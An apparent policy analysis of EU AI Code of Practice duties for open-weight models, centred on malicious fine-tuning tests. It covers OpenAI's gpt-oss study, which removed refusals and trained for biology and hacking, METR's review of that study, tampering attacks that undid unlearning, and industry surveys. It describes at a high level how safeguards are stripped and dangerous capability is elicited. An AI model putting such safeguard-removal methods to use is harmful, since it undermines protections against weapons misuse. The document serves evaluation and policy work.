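Suppose first that the model scores 60 without its refusals. The provider can justify the release only by relying on the refusals to keep the score at 5. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test the refusals in depth, and under Measure 5.1 they have to withstand the attacks that open release makes possible. If the model has ordinary refusal training, a cheap fine-tuning attack will probably bring the score close to 60. Measure 4.2 then prevents the release unless the provider finds a better safeguard.

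The provider could retrain the model without the dangerous biology in its pre-training data. This filtering is also a safeguard under Measure 5.1, so if the provider relied on it, testers would need to try a different attack, teaching the model the missing material.

The Code's reporting requirement makes it even harder to rely on refusals. Before release, the signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If the explanation relies on refusals, one such condition is that somebody fine-tunes the model to stop refusing. The provider should expect this soon after publication, since hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. It would then have reason to update the report, but could not restore the refusals in the altered copies.

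Now suppose the model scores only 30 without refusals. The provider can argue that the release would be acceptable even if every refusal disappeared. Its argument does not depend on the refusals, so Appendix 3.3 allows the provider to test them lightly. The provider may not need to attack the refusals to get this score, because it can test an equally capable internal version that never had refusal training.

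The provider's testers still have to draw out as much capability from the model as likely attackers could. Suppose they fine-tune it on biology texts that such an attacker could collect, and its score rises from 30 to 42. The limit is 40, so the provider cannot release the model as planned. If testing had stopped at 30, the provider would have approved the release. The decision therefore depends on whether Appendix 3.2 requires that last round of fine-tuning.

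| Test | Provider relies on refusals | Provider argues that none are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Capability without refusals | Yes, to show how much depends on them | Yes, as the starting point of the argument |
| Hostile prompts against the refusals | Yes, in depth | Lightly, if at all |
| Fine-tuning to remove the refusals | Yes, in depth | Only if no equally capable version without refusals exists |
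| Fine-tuning to bring out harmful capability | Yes, to match likely attackers | Yes, to match likely attackers |
| Fine-tuning to add harmful capability | Probably, within limits | Probably, within limits, and it may decide the outcome |

The Code allows a safety margin for later improvements in capability, and the provider might try to avoid the last test by widening that margin. It could assume that an attacker can add 15 points and check whether 30 plus 15 is still below 50. But without fine-tuning this model or a very similar one, the provider would have little basis for choosing 15 points instead of 5 or 30.

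On either route, the Model Report must compare the systemic risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. It must also describe how the testers elicited the model, how the safeguards meet Measure 5.1, and the safeguards' limitations. This lets the AI Office see whether a low risk estimate depends on the model's refusals, and how hard the provider tried to get past them.

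### Can a provider rely on an earlier model?

Appendix 2 allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if nobody tested it for malicious fine-tuning.

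The new model then has to meet three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Finally, no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable grounds, may suggest a material increase in risk.

If the reference model was only available as a hosted service, publishing the new model's weights is very likely a relevant difference. It creates a new scenario in which an attacker retrains the model privately. It also removes the provider's filters and monitoring, and the third condition mentions differences in safeguards. A provider would find it hard to justify ignoring release strategy, because Appendix 1.3.3 names it as a possible source of systemic risk, even though the condition does not.

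The comparison is fairer when the reference model is also open-weight. If people can already download an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, the new release may add little risk. But two models with similar scores at release may score differently after fine-tuning. One may need less data to learn a harmful skill, or may have scored low only because it refused more questions.

The exemption is narrower than its name suggests. It removes the duties to obtain independent external evaluations before release and to give outside evaluators free access afterwards, along with some publication and updating duties. It does not expressly remove the signatory's duty to run its own evaluations. The Code separately allows a signatory not to repeat earlier assessments of the same model that are still appropriate, but an assessment that assumed hosted access would hardly be appropriate for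 an open release.

The rule was narrower in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), where it applied only to models derived directly from a safe one, for example by compressing or fine-tuning it. Among other conditions, the changes could not foreseeably weaken safeguards or add risky capabilities. The drafters warned that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft*, published on Hugging Face, welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicate work. The final Code lets a signatory compare models that are not derived from each other, though it kept conditions on scenarios, scores and known differences.

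A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if evidence emerges that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. That delay may be reasonable for a hosted model, which the provider can restrict in the meantime, but an open-weight model will already have been available for download by the time the late tests reveal any danger.

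The Code separately exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the exempted model. It has no matching exemption from evaluation, so a signatory cannot skip testing just because a more capable open-weight model exists.

### Allowances for small firms

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may put less detail in their Model Reports. They can also ask the AI Office for help finding external evaluators and giving them access. Some internal management rules are lighter for these companies.

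None of these allowances lowers the standard for safeguards or elicitation. The third draft went further by letting small companies that could not meet its standards of scientific rigour agree on a suitable alternative with the AI Office. The final Code has no equivalent provision for evaluations, although a small firm might use its general principle of proportionality to argue for a cheaper method. The size of the company does not change what an attacker can do with the published weights.

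Few small firms are likely to need these allowances. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs say they drafted it assuming that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that hundreds of models may exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. Otherwise, smaller companies could face testing requirements designed for some of the largest AI developers.

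### How the wording changed between drafts

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already applied the safety rules to open-source systemic-risk models. It also included a performance indicator based on the engineering hours a provider spent on elicitation. The drafters removed that indicator in the third draft because it did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient. A fixed number of hours would have been easier to enforce, but a provider could have met it with poor work.

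The third draft, of March 2025, required safeguards to be proportionate and state-of-the-art. It asked signatories to consider how robust their safeguards were, and suggested red-teaming and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Its measures on safeguards did not mention fine-tuning attacks. The drafters added fine-tuning attacks to both Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3 of the final Code, so signatories can hardly claim that the Code doesn't cover them.

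The duty to match misuse actors' abilities also became stricter. The third draft required signatories to match the "realistic" elicitation abilities of potential misuse actors and noted that some might be unable to elicit the model fully. A provider could have used that to justify a weaker test. In the final Code, matching those actors' abilities is the minimum.

Other changes went the opposite way. The third draft expressly required scenarios to take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, including wilful misuse, whereas the final Code requires only "appropriate" scenarios. Testing under the draft also aimed to find the upper limit of a model's "current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities". The final Code dropped that phrase, which would have supported testing for capability gain. But it added the definition of elicitation that refers to capabilities someone can likely attain, and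 the glossary entry that extends "model" to versions without safeguards.

In the principles of the third draft, the European Commission included the possibility of adapting commitments to the different tools available to providers that freely release a model's weights. The final Code applies the same duties to all signatories, who are to consider their release strategy when choosing safeguards. Open-weight providers have fewer safeguards to choose from and must withstand a harder attack.

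### Legal weight

The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories that follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way.

That certainty is limited, because the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If a court decided that Article 55 requires malicious fine-tuning for every open-weight systemic-risk model, a signatory could not defend itself simply by arguing that the Code mentions it only as an example. In practice, though, the AI Office would probably find it difficult to punish a company for following a reasonable interpretation of a code that the Commission had endorsed.

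The AI Office can also clarify the Code's vague terms. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance, and the Office chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to ensure that companies apply the Code consistently. The Code's chairs recommended a review about every two years, with guidance on new developments in between. Guidance on what "sufficiently robust" means for a published model would resolve much of the uncertainty for signatories.

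### Who has signed

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Several small companies had left the list since April, but it still had the same large developers.

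Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere have all signed the Code and published open-weight models. They are committed to its provisions on safeguards and elicitation only for models in the systemic-risk class, and many of the models they have published are probably too small to qualify. If one of these companies releases the weights of a systemic-risk model in the EU, the Code's requirements apply in full.

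Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have also published the weights of major models, are not on the list of signatories. The Act still applies to any systemic-risk models they place on the EU market. The companies must show by other adequate means that they meet Article 55, but they need not use the Code's tiers, report format or definition of "model". A company could run a similar fine-tuning test without signing, or argue that another method identifies the same risks.

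A provider that stays outside the Code therefore has more freedom to dispute what adversarial testing means, but less assurance that the Commission will accept its interpretation. The Code may also affect non-signatories indirectly. CSET called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test advanced models, and suggested that it could shape expectations worldwide. If signatories routinely test their open-weight models with malicious fine-tuning before release, that practice could become part of the state of the art that Article 55 requires of every provider it covers.

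Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Meta therefore has until then, three years after it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, to show that the model complies.

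## How is a malicious fine-tuning test carried out?

In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer acts as the attacker. It removes the model's refusals, trains the model to be as good as possible at something dangerous, and measures the result. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's test of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The altered model stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability, and OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

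The AI Act probably did not require this test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours. If each GPU performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a fairly typical rate, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. But the provider of a larger open-weight model would face the same choices about which attacker to imagine, how to train the model and what to measure.

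### Why testers change the weights

Any test of a dangerous capability gives only a lower bound. If c is the highest score that any attack could get from the model, and s(a) is its score under attack a, then:

max s(a) ≤ c, over all attacks a that the tester tries

Trying more kinds of attack can raise the left side but never lower it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompts alone leave this bound too low, partly because there are too many possible prompts to search. The paper compares its approach to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times greater than expected.

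In one study, researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to suppress its knowledge of dual-use biology, and saved eight versions of the model for each method. Including one public model protected by TAR, they had 65 models, and they attacked each in eleven ways. Five attacks used prompts, and the other six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or disturbing its internal activity while it ran. Each attack had to work on biology questions in general, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge rather than a trick that forced one particular answer.

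The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25%, for the best version from five of the methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

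A tester who attacked the circuit-breaking model only with prompts would probably conclude that the knowledge was gone. TAR held up best, but its models often produced text that was not fluent.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the models. These fine-tuning attacks were small, with at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

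The attacks on the other models seem mostly to have recovered knowledge the models already had, because tampering raised the original model's score by only one point (first row of the table). If fine-tuning had instead taught the models biology, the higher score would not be a lower bound on hidden knowledge. This is a stronger concern for long training runs like OpenAI's, which measure what an attacker could reach with the model, not just what was in it at release.

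Tampering may also help testers of closed models. When Che and colleagues predicted how badly each model would do against the prompt attack that worked best against it, adding the tampering results to the prompt results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. They repeated the experiment on nine models with different refusal training, and fine-tuning attacks again tended to be more effective than prompt attacks. All nine derived from Llama 3 8B, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

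### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

That last assumption depends more on skill than on money. At $3 per GPU-hour, the original training run would have cost about $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker with the largest budget that fits OpenAI's description could have paid for that much computing, but would still have needed the data and expertise to use it.

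OpenAI trained the model with the internal tools it uses for its reasoning models. It relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in this way, the researchers expected further training to improve its abilities in the targeted dangerous fields but not to change its general ability much.

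The test covered biological and chemical capability and cybersecurity, two of the three risk categories in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks. OpenAI left out the third, AI self-improvement, because it judged the model far from the High level and thought modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. A provider that copied this design would not meet the Code's requirements, which also cover loss of control and harmful manipulation.

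### Removing the refusals

The first stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as a test of graduate-level science. The training settings needed only mild adjustment.

Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases whose developers estimated harm from how often the unaltered model refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI tested the version without refusals and also used it as a step towards more dangerous versions.

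### Training for biology

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. To push gpt-oss towards that level, the researchers trained it to use a web browser while answering biology questions, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially improved scores on such questions. They combined public and internal biology material, and added examples aimed at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which the model was furthest behind human experts.

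They measured the result with four main tests:

- Long-form questions ask about the five stages of creating a biological threat. Another AI model grades the answers against criteria that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific.
- The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually get from colleagues or hands-on practice.
- ProtocolQA asks the model to explain what went wrong in 108 altered versions of published laboratory procedures.
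- TroubleshootingBench does much the same with 52 procedures that experts had used themselves and that are not available online.

OpenAI published most of the scores only as charts, so the model scores in the table come from an unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and may contain small errors. They fit the paper's description of the results except for o3's tacit knowledge score, for which the table uses the paper's account. OpenAI's o3 was a closed model, and the researchers used a version without refusals.

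| Test (% correct) | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Best rival open-weight model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | about 1 point lower than gpt-oss | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 (80th percentile) |
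| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 42 (median) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

Removing refusals greatly raised scores on the long-form questions, which the released model always declined to answer. It made little difference elsewhere, because the other questions look harmless and the model was already answering them. Browsing then added 1 to 8 points, and the specialist biology training added 0.3 to 4.6. Some of these scores have margins of error several points wide, so the smaller gains may be noise.

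On this evidence, most of what an attacker could get from gpt-oss was already in the model or on the web. Expert data and OpenAI's own training tools added fairly little. This result partly reflects the extensive training gpt-oss had already had, and a model with less training might gain more from them.

The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on two of the tests and clearly worse on the two that involve fixing laboratory procedures. Both models scored below the experts on those two procedure tests. OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final release rather than the near-final version in the paper, also ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge.

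OpenAI also hired SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, to test the altered gpt-oss. On four further sets of questions, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio then gave the models longer design tasks and attacked them by hand, and judged the altered gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

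### Training for hacking

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition exercises in which players find a hidden string of text by breaking into a deliberately flawed program or decoding a message. The model could use standard security tools and browse the web, but OpenAI blocked sites with published solutions.

The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted one as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the released gpt-oss was within the margin of error. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. No model completed any of them unaided.

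The training that helped in biology helped little here. The released model never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing produced something useful in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

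The researchers tried other ways of raising the score, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, but none added more than four points. They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by simply trying again, using this formula for the share of challenges solved within k attempts:

pass(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for repeated attempts often failing in the same way. If p were 0.05 and every attempt were independent (α = 1), the model would reach 75% after about 27 attempts. With α = 0.5, it would need about 730. Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve to the real scores and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but someone breaking into a live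 system would struggle to stay hidden through hundreds of failures.

### The two release tests

One of the two questions OpenAI used these results to answer was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model did not reach that level, even after training with some of the best tools in the industry.

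The other question was whether the release would substantially advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. OpenAI answered no, because on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not ask this question about cybersecurity, where it compared gpt-oss only with o3.

OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025 under a permissive licence. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* states that the results contributed to that decision. Its conference version concludes more generally that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

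The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, describes the two questions as an absolute threshold and a relative one. He thinks this is the right rule for a company set on releasing weights, provided that different answers would have stopped the release. OpenAI describes its decision as holistic, so outsiders can't easily tell whether that condition held.

How gpt-oss compared with rival models also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI used them to confirm that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Even so, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench, while the best rival scored 18.4%.

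### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR, which later published its own account, saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the tests, and could question the researchers in a meeting. The results in the draft came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the company had tried the method first. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' comments.

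METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA scores more thoroughly | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and retested every model |
| Train on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added examples of laboratory procedures that contain errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published charts of this |
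| State what skills, data and computing the attacker has | Set out its threat model in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported scores for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for the High level and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

Several of these concerned ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using, so a model's classification could depend on this one test. An inflated score might have pushed gpt-oss over the classification threshold, and training that neglected the skill ProtocolQA tests might have kept it artificially below.

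METR counted the last recommendation in the table as only partly addressed. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Nobody outside the company can therefore check how OpenAI concluded from the scores that gpt-oss was below High. The Code is stricter because it requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers and justify them to the AI Office.

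OpenAI received 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. It rejected the urgent recommendation to use more elaborate software around the model in every test, because it expected little gain. It also rejected two other urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. The other was to estimate what an attacker could do by combining a closed model with an open one that answers whatever the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, because most of the questions are harmless, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

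METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out long experiments. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether the High threshold was set correctly. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or cases such as a biology company extensively retraining the model and publishing the result for others to build on.

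METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to how the criteria for High differed between the earlier draft and the published paper.

### What the test could have missed

Wallace and colleagues' training data was fairly small and had gaps. It included plenty of cryptography exercises, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. A criminal group with its own collection of such flaws might get better results, although few groups could match OpenAI in other respects.

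The researchers also did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had kept out of pre-training. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether this had worked, the researchers removed the refusals from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. It did about as well in biology as the model they were testing. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the text, but they acknowledge further pre-training could still help.

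OpenAI put less effort into the software around the model than into training it. The model used a simple browser or terminal, while other researchers have had better results in cybersecurity with systems that track progress and pass subtasks to other copies of a model. This kind of software might fix some of gpt-oss's weaknesses, such as poor time management, and anyone can add it to a published model years later. OpenAI describes its cyber results as probable lower bounds.

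Several of the tests were too easy or too hard to be informative. Once the researchers had bypassed the models' refusals, every model scored more than three times the expert baseline on the long-form questions, so that test could hardly show which one was more dangerous. OpenAI stopped reporting high-school hacking challenges in the model card for the same reason. Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges, so an improvement from fine-tuning could have gone unnoticed. In biology, the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High seems to rest mostly on the two tests of laboratory procedures.

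Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for the tasks OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps a novice, but these tests measured how well the model answered questions by itself. A model may answer questions better than an expert and still fail to get a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, or it may be more useful than its score suggests because it explains the basics patiently.

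The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. METR described o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, and weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, its next major release after o3, as High in biology. A model slightly weaker than o3 might therefore be only slightly below that threshold. OpenAI could also monitor o3 and cut off users, which it cannot do with gpt-oss.

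In biology, the comparison was with a version of o3 that never refused requests and was not available to the public. Wallace and colleagues treat this version as an upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It is therefore a reasonable benchmark for capability, but it probably overstates the help attackers already had.

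The comparison with rival open-weight models is biased in the other direction. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, so it probably understated what attackers could do with them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. This makes OpenAI's answer to the relative question more credible, at least for the skills it measured. It does not help answer the absolute question. The researchers warn that a series of releases could each add little but together reach a dangerous level.

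## Do developers of open-weight models run these tests?

Few developers of open-weight models have published a malicious fine-tuning test. OpenAI published one for gpt-oss in August 2025, and the US company Thinking Machines Lab published one for its Inkling models in July 2026. A survey of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025 found no example besides gpt-oss. The rarity of these tests does not excuse the other developers, because Article 55 requires evaluation to reflect the state of the art, which the Code defines as more advanced than what most companies do.

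### What the surveys found

The most systematic survey is by Casper and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. They used Hugging Face download figures from 15 October 2025 to pick the ten most popular organisations that had released a general-purpose language model that year. They then checked the technical report or model card of each organisation's most downloaded model for five kinds of safety measure that matter particularly for open-weight models.

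Of the ten organisations, only OpenAI reported tests in which someone tampered with the model. None reported training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, but some of them meant data used after pre-training, when filtering probably does less to make a model resist fine-tuning. None of the image and video generators in the survey came with a tampering test.

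Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, since it may have kept its test results private or thought the available methods too immature to use. Download counts also favour small models that are cheap to run, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, and the Act's testing duty does not apply to models of that size. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the industry normally publishes, but weak evidence that anyone has broken the law.

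The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies reported about elicitation with what Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires. It found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported several methods for their closed models, such as giving the model tools or letting it try a task many times.

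Anthropic also tested "helpful-only" versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lack the usual refusals, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI reported using such versions of GPT-5 where relevant, without specifying in which tests. A helpful-only version shows roughly what an attacker would get by removing a model's safeguards. The comparison found no sign that Meta, DeepSeek or Z.ai had tested their open-weight models without refusals, even though attackers could download the weights of those models but not those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

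*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also found large differences between developers. The study was written in July 2025, just before the gpt-oss release, and posted again in February 2026. It notes that Anthropic had flagged a potentially high weapons risk in its closed model Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek had published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The example shows that two companies can treat models of similar general ability very differently, although general benchmarks are a poor measure of weapons risk, as the study partly concedes.

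### Practice by developer

The table combines these surveys with what is known about some newer models. The information on the 2025 models, except Llama 4, comes from Casper and colleagues.

| Developer | Model | Fine-tuning attacks | Other relevant disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (2025) | Yes, for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Separate paper with method and results |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling, Inkling-Small (2026) | Yes, to find worst-case capabilities | Account of its tests and reasons for release |
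| Google | Gemma 3 (2025) | No mention | One to three sentences on safe training data |
| Google | Gemma 4 (2026) | Report refers to the same safety evaluations as Gemini | See below |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano (2025) | No mention | A paragraph on safe training data |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (2025) | No mention | One to three sentences on safe training data |
| DeepSeek | R1 (2025) | No mention | Nothing on any of the five measures |
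| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (2025) | No mention | Nothing on any of the five measures |
| Meta | Llama 4 (2025) | No elicitation methods mentioned | No public assessment against Meta's own safety framework |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (2026) | Neither survey covers it | Technical report; two government institutes tested its hacking ability |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Neither survey covers it | As of July 2025, only a framework for moderating inputs |

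Five of these developers (NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Meta) appear only with models from 2025, and they may have tested later models differently.

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Gemini models are closed, so attackers cannot retrain them privately. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Future of Life Institute lists better prompts, repeated attempts, tools and software built around the model as elicitation methods, but not fine-tuning. If Google used only those methods on Gemma 4, its tests covered the attackers a hosted model faces but not those who download the weights and fine-tune them.

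OpenAI has released other open-weight models since gpt-oss. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that check text against a safety policy written by the user. Someone who wants a dangerous model would probably gain little by starting from these instead of gpt-oss, so the original test likely covers most of the risk.

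Mistral's case may matter most for the EU, because Mistral is a European company that has signed the Code. It offered Mistral Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights later that month. *Introducing Mistral Large 4* gives the model's size as 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, meaning they are used for any one token. The rule of thumb for training compute counts only active parameters, so the model would cross the Act's threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10)).

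Mistral's 1T model is plausibly in the systemic-risk class. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* that Mistral used 4,000 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell GPUs. If each performed 10^15 useful operations per second, a reasonable guess for that generation, they would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Ortiz also reports that Mistral promotes the model as strong in both offensive and defensive cybersecurity. Offensive cyber capability is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, so if the model is in the systemic-risk class, Mistral's tests should have drawn out as much capability as likely attackers could get by fine-tuning it. The AI Office could check this in the Model Report even if Mistral never published the results.

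### A second published example

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains how the company decided to release Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". In an August 2026 version of their paper, Casper and colleagues still named gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model they knew of with a reported test of this kind, but that was already out of date.

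The company tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and offensive hacking, including whether it could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. The non-profit FAR.AI separately tested both areas, and Apollo Research looked for signs of loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users. Harmful manipulation was the only one of the Code's four compulsory risks that had no outside tester named for it.

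Inkling was not among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines Lab mainly asked whether releasing it would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. The lab also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make harmful capabilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

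A comparison of that kind would not be enough under the Code, which requires risk tiers based on what a model can do. A model could be no more dangerous than its rivals and still reach an unacceptable tier if they do too. The company itself calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The example is relevant to the legal question mainly because a second developer, much younger than OpenAI, considered a fine-tuning study a normal part of preparing for an open release.

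### Tests by outsiders

Government institutes also test open-weight models, but their most prominent published test of 2026 did not involve changing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot offered it only as a hosted model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. TechInformed later reported that Moonshot had released them.

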